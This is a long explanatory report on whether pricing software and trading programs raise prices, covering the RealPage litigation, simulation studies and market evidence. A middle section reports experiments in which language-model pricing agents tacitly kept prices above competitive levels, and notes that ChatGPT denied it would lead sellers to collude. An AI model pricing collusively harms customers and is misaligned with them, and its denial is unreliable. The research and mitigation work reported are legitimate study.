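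The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the largest apartment managers in the country, describes how the company sent RealPage data every day on how many tenants had renewed their leases, on what terms and at what price. Pinnacle also reviewed the recommendations daily and used them to set rents. LRO instead relied on data that landlords entered themselves, which sometimes included private information.

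RealPage says its software gives much more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. The software uses other landlords' data mainly to estimate how many tenants a rent increase would drive away, and that estimate can be enough to raise rents.

### Two landlords and one program

Suppose two neighbouring buildings have 105 apartments each. Both landlords charge $1,600 a month, and each has 100 tenants and no costs that depend on how many apartments are occupied. If one landlord raises the rent by $80, five tenants leave. Four leave the neighbourhood and one moves next door. The landlord's monthly income falls from $160,000 to $159,600. An $80 cut would attract five more tenants but would also lower income to $159,600, so neither landlord has a reason to change the rent.

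Now both landlords use one program, which looks for the rents that maximize their combined income. A tenant who moves from one building to the other no longer counts as a loss. Raising the rent in one building by $80 costs its landlord $400 but earns the other landlord another $1,600. If tenants respond to larger changes at the same rate, combined income is highest at a rent of $1,800.

| | Rent | Tenants | Monthly income |
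|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord decides alone | $1,600 each | 100 each | $160,000 each |
| Both accept the program's rent | $1,800 each | 90 each | $162,000 each |
| The first landlord rejects it, the second accepts | $1,640 and $1,800 | 100 and 88 | $164,000 and $158,400 |

The landlords haven't spoken to each other, and neither needs to know what the other charges. Each landlord earns an extra $2,000 a month, while their 180 remaining tenants together pay $36,000 more. Another 20 people have had to find somewhere else to live.

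A landlord would do better still by rejecting the recommendation while the neighbour accepted it. Members of a cartel face the same temptation, which is why it matters how easily a manager can override the software. A manager who has to justify each rejection, and can't see how the program arrived at $1,800, may never try $1,640.

The program could also arrive at $1,800 by mistake. Suppose it calculates the best rent for each building separately, but estimates how tenants respond using months in which both landlords raised their rents together. After an $80 increase in both buildings, each loses a net four tenants instead of five, because the one who moves next door is replaced by one moving the other way. Based on a loss of only four tenants for every $80, the program would keep recommending increases until the rent reached $1,800, even though nobody had programmed it to consider the neighbour's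 income.

Calder-Wang and Kim list errors of this kind among the possible causes of high rents, along with programs that learn to coordinate and rules that someone deliberately wrote into the software. It is unclear from RealPage's published descriptions whether its programs use the tenant response for one building or for all its clients' buildings together.

### Separating better forecasts from coordination

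Good pricing software might raise rents without coordination, by responding sooner when demand grows. To separate this effect from that of coordination, Calder-Wang and Kim assembled rents and occupancy for 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2019. They used archived websites, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when they started. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the apartments, used it.

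The first comparison uses the recession that began in 2008. Software that only tracks demand should lower rents in a slump and raise them in a boom, while software that only coordinates landlords should raise them in both. In 2009, rents in buildings that used the software were about 4% lower than in similar buildings without it in the same city. By 2015, they were nearly 3% higher.

The software therefore responded faster to demand, so some renters paid less. The evidence that these lower rents also filled more apartments is weaker, because only one of Calder-Wang and Kim's three statistical methods found a clear rise in occupancy in 2009.

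Landlords coordinating and software tracking demand could each explain the higher rents of 2015, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods where different shares of apartments used the same program. Rents were higher and occupancy was lower where more buildings used it, whereas the two should move in the same direction if the software only tracked demand. For every ten percentage points of YieldStar's local share, its users' rents were about 0.4% higher and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. The figures for LRO were 0.7% and 0.6 points.

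Unusually strong local demand can't easily explain this pattern, because it would have filled apartments. Rising costs could explain it if they happened to rise most where the software was spreading.

The third step is to estimate each building's costs. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data raise rents by 1%, they lose only about 1.3%. With these figures, one can calculate the profit margin that would maximise a landlord's own profit, and the margin that would maximise the joint profit of everyone on the same software. Subtracting either margin from the actual rent gives an estimate of the building's costs.

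The two theories therefore imply different costs for the same building, and only one set can be right. A building's costs shouldn't depend on how many similar buildings compete with it, because a rival across the street doesn't make a roof more expensive to repair. If a theory's implied costs vary with the competition, the margins it assumes are probably wrong.

Between 2009 and 2017, pricing by landlords who used YieldStar fit a model in which they maximized their joint profit better than one in which each maximized its own. The same was true among landlords who used LRO, but there was no clear sign of coordination between the two groups. This is some evidence that the software itself mattered, since a general loss of competition among landlords would also have appeared between the groups.

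The effect averaged $25 a month, but it was below $9 in a quarter of local markets and above $37 in another quarter. RealPage's programs cover about 4.2 million apartments, so the total comes to about $105 million a month, or roughly $1.25 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim write "$1.5 billion", which doesn't match their monthly figure. They think the true cost is higher, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

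When RealPage bought LRO in 2017, the vendors of nearly all such software became one company. If sharing a vendor leads firms to coordinate rents, rents should have risen most where YieldStar and LRO had split the market. But Calder-Wang and Kim found no clear effect on rents or occupancy in the following year. They attribute this to RealPage having kept the two programs and their databases separate, though they acknowledge that a lack of coordination would also explain it. They calculate that the difference would grow to $53 a month if the merged company did coordinate all its clients.

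### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers' estimate for 2023 was much larger, at $70 a month for each apartment that used RealPage's software, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion in total. The Council calculated what coordination among landlords would cost. It assumed that they coordinated, citing the work of Calder-Wang and Kim, and didn't test whether they did.

The calculation depends on how sensitive renters are to price. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses 4.79% of its tenants, but if all buildings raise rents by 1%, together they lose only 1.93%. The economists assumed that the loss falls in a straight line between these two figures as more apartments use the same program, so it is about 4.1% when a quarter of a city's apartments use it. A landlord's most profitable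 margin is, by the standard formula, 1 divided by this sensitivity, so the margin rises from 21% of the rent to about 24.5%.

Both sensitivities come from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The 2026 version has lower ones, but those would make the Council's estimate larger, so they can't explain why it is almost three times Calder-Wang and Kim's. Average rents were similar in the two studies, so they are unlikely to explain the gap either. The straight line is a more likely cause, because it replaces the detailed pattern of which buildings compete with which, and the Council had data only for whole metropolitan areas. The Council describes its figures as a guide to the size of the average cost, not as precise values.

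RealPage complained that the White House economists had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

### The case for the software

RealPage's main defence is that landlords are free to follow, modify or ignore its recommendations. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them. If that figure is right, managers reject hundreds of thousands of recommendations across millions of apartments.

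The share of recommendations that landlords accept is a poor measure of coordination. A manager who receives a recommendation of $1,800 and charges $1,780 has rejected it, but the tenant still pays $180 more than if the two landlords had set their rents independently. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove coordination, because landlords in a competitive market would also accept most recommendations from a program that forecast demand well.

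The industry also argues that the software lowers rents when demand is weak. An empty apartment earns nothing, so landlords who ask too much lose income they can't recover. AAMD's *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, a landlord association's defence, points out that the programs recommend lower rents when apartments stay vacant longer. A lawyer for RealPage told the news organisation ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

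The 2009 results support part of this defence, but software can respond to demand and coordinate landlords at the same time. Calder-Wang and Kim separated the two effects in Seattle and found that in 2009, when few landlords used the software, its quick response to the slump outweighed any coordination, so its users charged less. By 2019 many more landlords used it, demand was strong, and both effects pushed rents up.

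Prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within eleven months of adopting the software. This is weak evidence without a comparison to rents in similar buildings over the same months.

In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that landlords never had much to gain from coordination. US apartment buildings were 94.3% occupied in February 2026, and a full building can't take in a neighbour's departing tenants. In the two-landlord example, the program raised rents because one of every five departing tenants moved next door. If the building next door were full, that tenant would have to go elsewhere, and the program would gain nothing by counting both landlords' income.

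They also argue that sharing data can strengthen competition. A landlord who knows that a neighbouring landlord has many empty apartments may cut the rent to attract tenants, and the neighbour then has to follow. A landlord with a good forecast also has less reason to leave an apartment empty in the hope of finding a higher-paying tenant next month. Both effects would lower rents and fill more apartments.

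Their first argument fits an effect of about 1.5%, which is small compared with the double-digit overcharges of many cartels. The other two fit the evidence less well, because from 2012 to 2018 buildings with the software had more empty apartments than similar buildings without it, and they had the most where many neighbours used the same program. Doane and colleagues base their argument on a mathematical model and computer experiments, and two of them have consulted on price-fixing cases of this kind.

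Another objection is that a vendor shouldn't want to recommend excessive rents. In the example, each landlord would earn $2,000 more by rejecting the recommendation while the other accepted it, so a vendor that advised each landlord separately would recommend a lower rent. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordination could also help a vendor keep clients, because the benefit grows as more landlords join.

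Landlords who share data might also raise rents without coordinating, because each knows more about the market. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating this effect from collusion, but the preliminary draft doesn't yet report how large either effect is.

### The federal settlement

On 24 November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement that limits what the software may do. The settlement needs a judge's approval, but RealPage agreed to follow it in the meantime.

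| Part of the software | What the settlement allows |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | The building owner's own private data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Other landlords' private data, if it is at least a year old and not from a current lease |
| Geographic detail in the models | Nothing narrower than a state, or than the whole country for future models trained on private data |
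| Automatic acceptance | Allowed if each landlord chooses its own settings |
| Limits on rent changes | Allowed if they treat increases and cuts alike and each landlord sets them |

One exception is for new buildings. An owner without two years of suitable records may use data from someone else's building, but only if that building is in a different metropolitan area. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords about their private data, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

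RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing in its settlement with the Justice Department. According to Common Dreams, the company said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had made or planned. Common Dreams also quotes a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project who called the deal a "sham settlement" and objected that landlords can fix prices with public data too. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the department to explain how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules.

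The two-landlord example suggests this question is reasonable. Under the settlement, the program could no longer use the neighbour's current rents. But if the two buildings had always raised their rents together, each building's own records would still show only four tenants leaving for every $80 increase. A program that relied on those records could keep recommending $1,800 to both. Doane and colleagues object to the same limits for the opposite reason. They think the limits remove the detailed, current data that would make landlords compete harder.

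The department has also proposed settlements with some of RealPage's largest clients. The one with Pinnacle, filed on 4 September 2026, is stricter than RealPage's in one respect, because it bars Pinnacle from using another company's pricing software trained on other landlords' data, however old. Pinnacle must also let the department inspect the code of its own pricing program and cooperate in the case against the remaining landlords.

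### What the renters won

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, handled the combined case. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that the court approved the landlords' settlements in a 15 October 2026 filing. The settlement money is for people who rented an apartment covered by RealPage's software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025.

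The settlements total $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Before legal fees, that is about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments, or three to four months of the rent increase that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate. The landlords deny wrongdoing but agreed to change some of their practices. The website doesn't list RealPage among the settling companies.

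Several states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage. The company argued that its settlement with the Justice Department had made those claims pointless, and the states asked the federal court in North Carolina to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia is separately suing RealPage and several landlords, and a judge there cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). RealPage is also challenging a New York law that bans such software.

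A settlement shows what a company has agreed to pay or change, but it doesn't prove that the company broke the law or that rents were too high. A landlord with a strong defence might pay to avoid years of legal costs, and tenants with a strong case might accept a small sum because they could lose at trial. Judges who approve such deals consider whether the terms are fair to the tenants or in the public interest, not whether the accusations are true. According to the settlement website, the court "has not decided who is right or wrong".

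RealPage's settlement with the federal government doesn't establish that its pricing software is legal. RealPage may regard its new design as approved, but the settlement doesn't bind the courts that will hear the remaining cases, and other vendors aren't parties to it.

Before the landlords settled, the Nashville court decided to judge the case under the *rule of reason*, which requires the accuser to show that the harm to competition outweighs the benefits. US courts use this test for less clear-cut arrangements, but they treat a plain agreement between competitors to fix prices as illegal in itself, or *per se*, whether or not it did any harm. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court chose the rule of reason because the landlords had started using the software at different times, hadn't communicated directly, hadn't handed over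 their pricing completely and had no way to enforce a common price. A federal court in Seattle chose the per se rule in a similar case against Yardi, a smaller vendor of rent-setting software.

Economic evidence becomes central under the rule of reason, because a court would have to weigh an increase of $25 a month against the lower rents of 2009.

### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests accused several operators on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating room rates through shared pricing software. The software came from Rainmaker, which had sold LRO to RealPage. A federal judge dismissed the case, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal.

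The hotels had started using the software at different times and were free to reject its recommendations, as the landlords were. The main difference between the cases was that the guests didn't claim the program pooled the hotels' private information to set rates for their competitors. Without such pooling, the judge saw no sign of an agreement among the hotels. On appeal, the guests no longer claimed such an agreement and argued only that the hotels' separate contracts with the vendor restrained competition. The appeals court disagreed, because the contracts didn't limit how any hotel set its prices.

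In the apartment case, landlords gave RealPage information that would help set their competitors' rents. Businesses normally keep such data secret, so the landlords' willingness to share it suggests that they expected their competitors to share theirs too. A hotel, by contrast, can buy a program because it is useful, without expecting its competitors to do the same.

The courts dismissed the hotel case before any trial on the evidence, so their rulings don't show that the software left room rates unchanged. Shared software can raise prices even if it pools no private data. In the two-landlord example, tenants pay $1,800 whether the program pools both landlords' records or misjudges each building's tenants separately. However, only the pooling would give the tenants evidence of an agreement.

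## Can separate pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to?

In simulated markets, separate pricing programs often learn to charge well above the competitive level, although they can't communicate and nobody has told them to cooperate. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose in small local markets once every station seemed to have adopted pricing software. This evidence concerns sellers with separate owners, so only part of it applies to a fleet, whose operator can choose one price for all its agents.

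### Why a price cut may not pay

Suppose two sellers offer similar products to 100 potential customers a day, and each product costs $1 to make. If the sellers consider only today's profit, each ends up charging $1.47 and earning about $22 a day. A single owner of both would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 a day from each product.

When both sellers charge $1.92, either can earn more that day by undercutting the other. If one drops to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92, it earns $41 and its rival earns $20. But if the rival retaliates, and both prices fall to $1.47 for a day before returning to $1.92, the seller that cut its price first gains about $7 on the first day and loses more than $11 on the second. A seller that expects this response does better to keep its price at $1.92.

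Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used this market to find out whether simple programs could learn the same lesson from experience. Their programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every option and adjusts it after seeing the result. Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only what the two sellers charged in the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the program keeps 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores. After each period it updates one of them:

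new score = 85% of the old score + 15% of (profit + 0.95 × the best score in the next situation)

The last term lets a program learn that undercutting is costly, even though it has no concept of a price war. If the rival responds to a cut with a low price, even the program's best next option has a low score, and some of that low score carries back to the decision to cut. At first the programs choose prices almost entirely at random, but they do so less often over time.

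Across 1,000 repetitions, the programs earned an average of 85% of the extra profit a single owner would have made. When Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how long they experimented, the figure stayed between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned to retaliate, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. To check, the researchers waited until prices had settled, then took control of one program for a single period and made it undercut the other. The other program lowered its price in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had cut its price lost more than it gained.

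The details also look like punishment. When both programs had been charging $1.78, the rival's next price was about $1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both prices fell by more than the cut, which would be strange if the programs were only drifting back to their usual prices. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profit.

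### Slow learners

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. With one common choice of settings, the average was 850,000, or eight years if sellers changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the programs have finished learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

Their own results show a limit to such training, because each program had mostly learned to deal with one particular rival. When they took programs that had already learned to cooperate and paired them with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, but that could still mean tens of thousands of price changes.

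More complicated markets also weakened cooperation. The extra profit fell to 64% with three sellers, to 56% with four, and to below 60% when a rival entered and left the market at random. The experiment shows that simple programs can learn to keep prices high, but it is a poor guide to how often they would in a real market.

### German petrol stations

Germany makes petrol stations' prices public, so a station's software can detect a rival's price change almost at once. Researchers can't see which stations use pricing software, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) infers it from the prices.

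Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to its rivals, how its prices reacted to the cost of crude oil, and how they reacted to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available, judging by vendors' advertising.

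Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might adopt it because business is already improving, and its margin would have risen anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that head office was supporting it. Such support makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its local trade. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

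Fuel stations without a local rival gained nothing from adopting pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the algorithms, and margins were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. With that increase, a station that used to make 8 cents on a litre would make about 11.

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because a station with no competitors should also have benefited if the software had only helped predict demand. The speed of the stations' responses may explain how. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A cut that a rival matches within minutes attracts hardly any extra customers. If only one of two stations has the software, the slower station gains little by undercutting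 the faster one, but the faster one can still profitably undercut the slower one.

This doesn't show that the programs learned to collude on their own, because somebody could have written a rule that matches every price cut. Nobody outside the industry knows whether the stations in each market used different programs or the same one. Harrington (2024) notes that many stations across Germany adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems, so some of these markets may resemble RealPage's clients more than the separate programs in the simulation. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or vendor, and recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software.

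### Language models and their instructions

Slow learning is much less of an obstacle for large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the text they are trained on already includes a good deal about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two sellers in the same simulated market. Each copy saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own results, and could leave itself notes for the next period. Neither copy knew how demand worked or that its rival was also software. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods.

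How high the prices were depended on a few words in the instructions. All agents had to maximise long-run profit. A cautious version added that they shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. An aggressive version encouraged risky strategies and added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to high prices in 21 runs each, but prices were clearly higher with the cautious wording, and total profits came close to what a single owner would earn. The aggressive wording gave the agents no new information, since agents with either version always agreed, when asked, that undercutting sells more.

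The agents' notes suggest that prices stayed high partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the notes mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by about four cents on average. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about as much.

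However, the agents retaliated only mildly. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the cautious instructions cut theirs by about one cent on average in the next period. With such a weak response, dropping the price from $1.92 to $1.66 in the two-seller example would stay profitable for a long time. The average may include a few sharp reactions, but the agents may also have overestimated the danger of a price war. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the cautious instructions with one given the aggressive instructions, the aggressive agent charged less and earned more.

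This differs from what Calvano and colleagues found, since their programs usually had little to gain by changing their behaviour. A firm that noticed its language model was pricing too cautiously could change the instructions and take customers from its rival. High prices that depend on such caution may therefore not last, unless the firms fail to notice it or prefer to leave the instructions alone.

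Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the cautious wording in February 2026, using GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, and the sellers earned about 43% of the extra profit a single owner could have made. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the cautious wording and 29% with the aggressive wording.

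Garra also tried three ways to bring prices down. A warning in the instructions lowered them somewhat. Reducing the sellers' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. Adding another seller that entered at random had the largest effect.

A shop owner can't rule out collusion by asking the pricing software. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

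### Do all sellers need the same model?

Real firms don't all use the same model with the same instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025), Keppo, Li and colleagues started with two identical copies of a DeepSeek model and changed one thing at a time.

| The two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Identical models that value future profit | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
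| One model that values future profit and one that ignores it | 10% |
| One model that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Identical models that ignore future profit | about 0% |

Identical models thus kept prices high more easily than a language model paired with a Q-learning program. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of program can't interpret each other's prices. Slow learning could also contribute, because these runs lasted at most 1,000 periods, while the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands. The table also shows that a shared model isn't enough, since two copies of one model cooperated much less when their goals or information differed.

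With more sellers, prices stayed further above the competitive level than Keppo and colleagues report. Three identical models charged $2.00, exactly what a single owner of all three would charge under the researchers' demand formula. Four charged $1.63. Five never settled on a common price, and the lowest price in the last period averaged $1.51. The researchers put this only 3% above the competitive level, but they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same formula gives about $1.31 for five sellers, so even the lowest price was about 15% above the competitive level.

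Language models from several companies can also keep prices high. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested inexpensive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they gained 79% of the extra profit that a single owner of all four would make. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying.

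On average, markets with a mixture of models were not significantly less collusive than markets with only one. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini started with high prices and tended to pull the others' prices up, while Claude followed its rivals' price cuts. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which sellers choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much there as identical pairs.

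In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high, but its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. As in the merger paradox, sellers that compete less aggressively let their rivals gain. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore miss the one that had raised the price.

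These results suggest that if many sellers relied on one model, prices would depend heavily on which model it was. Four shops that all used DeepSeek would charge much less than four that all used Claude, at least with the versions and instructions that Lee tested. An update to a popular model could also change prices in many markets at once, without any shop deciding to change them. But a rule that only required competitors to use different companies' models might achieve little, since markets with a mix of models were often just as collusive.

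### High prices without punishment

Separate learning programs can also arrive at high prices because they misjudge how customers respond. The program for the two landlords in the earlier example made this mistake when it learned from months in which both rents had risen together.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells

2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × its rival's price

The competitive price is then 1.56, and a single owner of both sellers would charge 2.08. Each program estimates demand only from its own prices and sales. If the two programs try out prices independently, each estimates that raising its price by 1 loses 1 unit of sales, and both settle at 1.56. If their prices always rise and fall together, each estimates a loss of only 0.6 units, because its rival's higher price adds 0.4 units to its sales. Both then settle at 2.08, although neither has punished or even observed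 the other.

Between these extremes, the price is

2.5 ÷ (1.6 − 0.4*r*)

where *r* measures how closely the two sellers' price experiments move together, from 0 for independent experiments to 1 for identical ones. At *r* = 0.5, for example, both charge about 1.79.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that ignore their rivals and learn by adding independent random changes to their own prices. If these experiments fade over time, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level, depending on chance. If the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices become competitive, but the continued experiments cost the sellers money.

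A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand estimates learns the true demand and earns more than one that ignores them. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller should want to include them, and that prices become competitive once they all do. They don't regard ignoring rivals' prices as a reliable way to keep prices high.

This conclusion depends on the sellers experimenting independently, which they may not do if they share a model or a vendor. If the same software tests a higher price in every shop on the same morning, the prices never move separately. Even a shop that records its competitors' prices then can't tell how customers would respond if it alone charged more. Wu and Zeevi also cite a 2026 theoretical paper by Cao and Hu, which shows that a shared AI model can produce prices above the competitive level. An investigator who looked only for retaliation would find none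 in such a case.

### What applies to a fleet with one operator

An operator that controls both sellers here, like the one that controlled all three in the earlier cartel example, doesn't need to collude. It can charge $1.92 from the first day. Slow learning, a lack of information about rivals and other things that weaken collusion between separate programs therefore don't protect the customers of a single fleet.

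The experiments are more relevant to competition between operators. If two robotaxi companies each use their own program to set all their fares, they are two sellers, however many cars they own. In the simulations, two sellers often kept prices high without an agreement. However, none of the studies covers robotaxi fares, and real companies' costs and demand change far more than those in the simulated markets.

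The German petrol stations provide the closest evidence for a fleet whose competitors are people who set their own prices. Margins there didn't rise when only some of the local stations adopted the software, so a fleet probably can't rely on tacit collusion with human rivals. It may still be able to raise prices if it controls enough of the market, because customers then have few alternatives.

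## Do coordinated trading programs take money from ordinary investors?

Trading programs take some money from ordinary investors, but the best-measured loss comes from fast firms acting separately, so it doesn't require central control. That loss is about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade, and investors' overall trading costs have fallen since programs replaced people on trading floors. A single trader with large positions in two linked markets could do more damage. India's securities regulator, SEBI, accuses the US trading firm Jane Street of causing such damage on 21 days, which the firm denies. Rival trading programs can also learn to compete less, as pricing programs do, but the evidence for trading programs comes from simulations.

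### A race for an outdated price

A *market maker* offers to buy and to sell the same share, and earns the gap between the two prices, called the *spread*. Suppose a market maker's program in London offers to buy a share at £9.99 and sell it at £10.01. Prices in Chicago then jump, and every well-connected firm can infer that the share is now worth £10.05.

1. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01.
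2. Several fast firms send orders to buy at £10.01.
3. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, usually in order of arrival.
4. If a buy order comes first, the buyer gains 4 pence a share at the market maker's expense. The cancellation and the other buy orders fail.

Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. Nobody in the race has secret information, and equally fast computers wouldn't prevent it, because the exchange would still receive one message first.

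Ordinary investors help cover the market maker's losses from these races, even though they don't take part in them. Suppose the market maker loses £4 (4 pence on each of 100 shares) once for every 8,000 shares it trades with ordinary investors. To recover the loss, it has to charge them an extra 0.05 pence a share, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade of 1,000 shares.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) report in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that the real cost is about the same. Standard market data leave out orders and cancellations that arrive too late, so they show the winner of a race but not the losers. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders and cancellations, about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015.

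"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race a minute between trading firms to act first in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares.

Six firms won 82% of the races to trade at outdated prices. They did about 80% of the buying and selling at those prices, but had posted only 42% of the outdated offers that were taken. Money therefore flowed from other traders to these six, although the others included slower professional firms as well as small investors.

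Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, but they extrapolated this figure from one exchange's data, which are now eleven years old.

The races happen because separate firms compete with each other. If one operator controlled all the fast programs, it would have no reason to race them against each other, but it could still trade against other people's outdated offers before they were updated. An exchange could remove most of the advantage of speed by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then matching them all at one price.

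### What investors gain from automated market makers

A program can revise its offers in hundreds of companies' shares as soon as news arrives, which a person on a trading floor couldn't do. The firm running it therefore has less risk of trading at an outdated price and needs fewer staff, so it can accept a narrower spread between its buying and selling prices.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld tested this in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, for some shares before others. This made the earlier shares easier to trade by program, so the researchers could compare them with the rest. Spreads narrowed as automated trading grew, mainly for large companies.

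An investor in the London study paid just over £3 to trade £10,000 of shares, and 50 pence of that went to trading programs that won races to trade first. Banning trading programs would save the investor the 50 pence but could easily raise the other trading costs by more.

The fall in trading costs doesn't justify the race for faster trading. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms have since cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths or less, but investors have gained much less from this.

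### Moving one market to profit in another

A trader may lose money on purpose in a small market to move prices in a larger one. Suppose a share index stands at 100. A trader buys 1,000 units of the underlying shares at an average price of 101, which pushes the index up to 102. The trader then sells 10,000 contracts at 102, each of which pays the buyer whatever the index is worth at the close.

The trader then sells the shares for an average of 100.50, and the index falls back to 100. The trader loses 500 on the shares but gains 2 on each contract, or 20,000 across all the contracts. That 20,000 comes from the people who bought the contracts.

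Separate traders would have no reason to do the same, because whoever bought the shares would lose 500 and a stranger would collect the 20,000. The scheme needs one person or firm to control both positions, but it doesn't need many programs or accounts. It also fails if enough other traders realise that 102 is too high and sell shares until the price falls.

### The case against Jane Street

On 3 July 2025 SEBI accused Jane Street of using such a scheme with Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Its interim order, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), focuses on days when index options expired. A *call option* gains value when the index rises and a *put option* when it falls. On expiry days, trading in Bank Nifty options can be hundreds of times as large as trading in the banks' shares.

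The order describes 17 January 2024 in most detail. Bank shares had opened sharply lower, apparently because of disappointing results from HDFC Bank.

| Time | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Jane Street buys ₹43.7 billion | It buys puts and sells calls, adding bets on a fall equivalent to ₹321 billion of shares |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | It sells ₹53.7 billion | It closes some bets and lets others expire |
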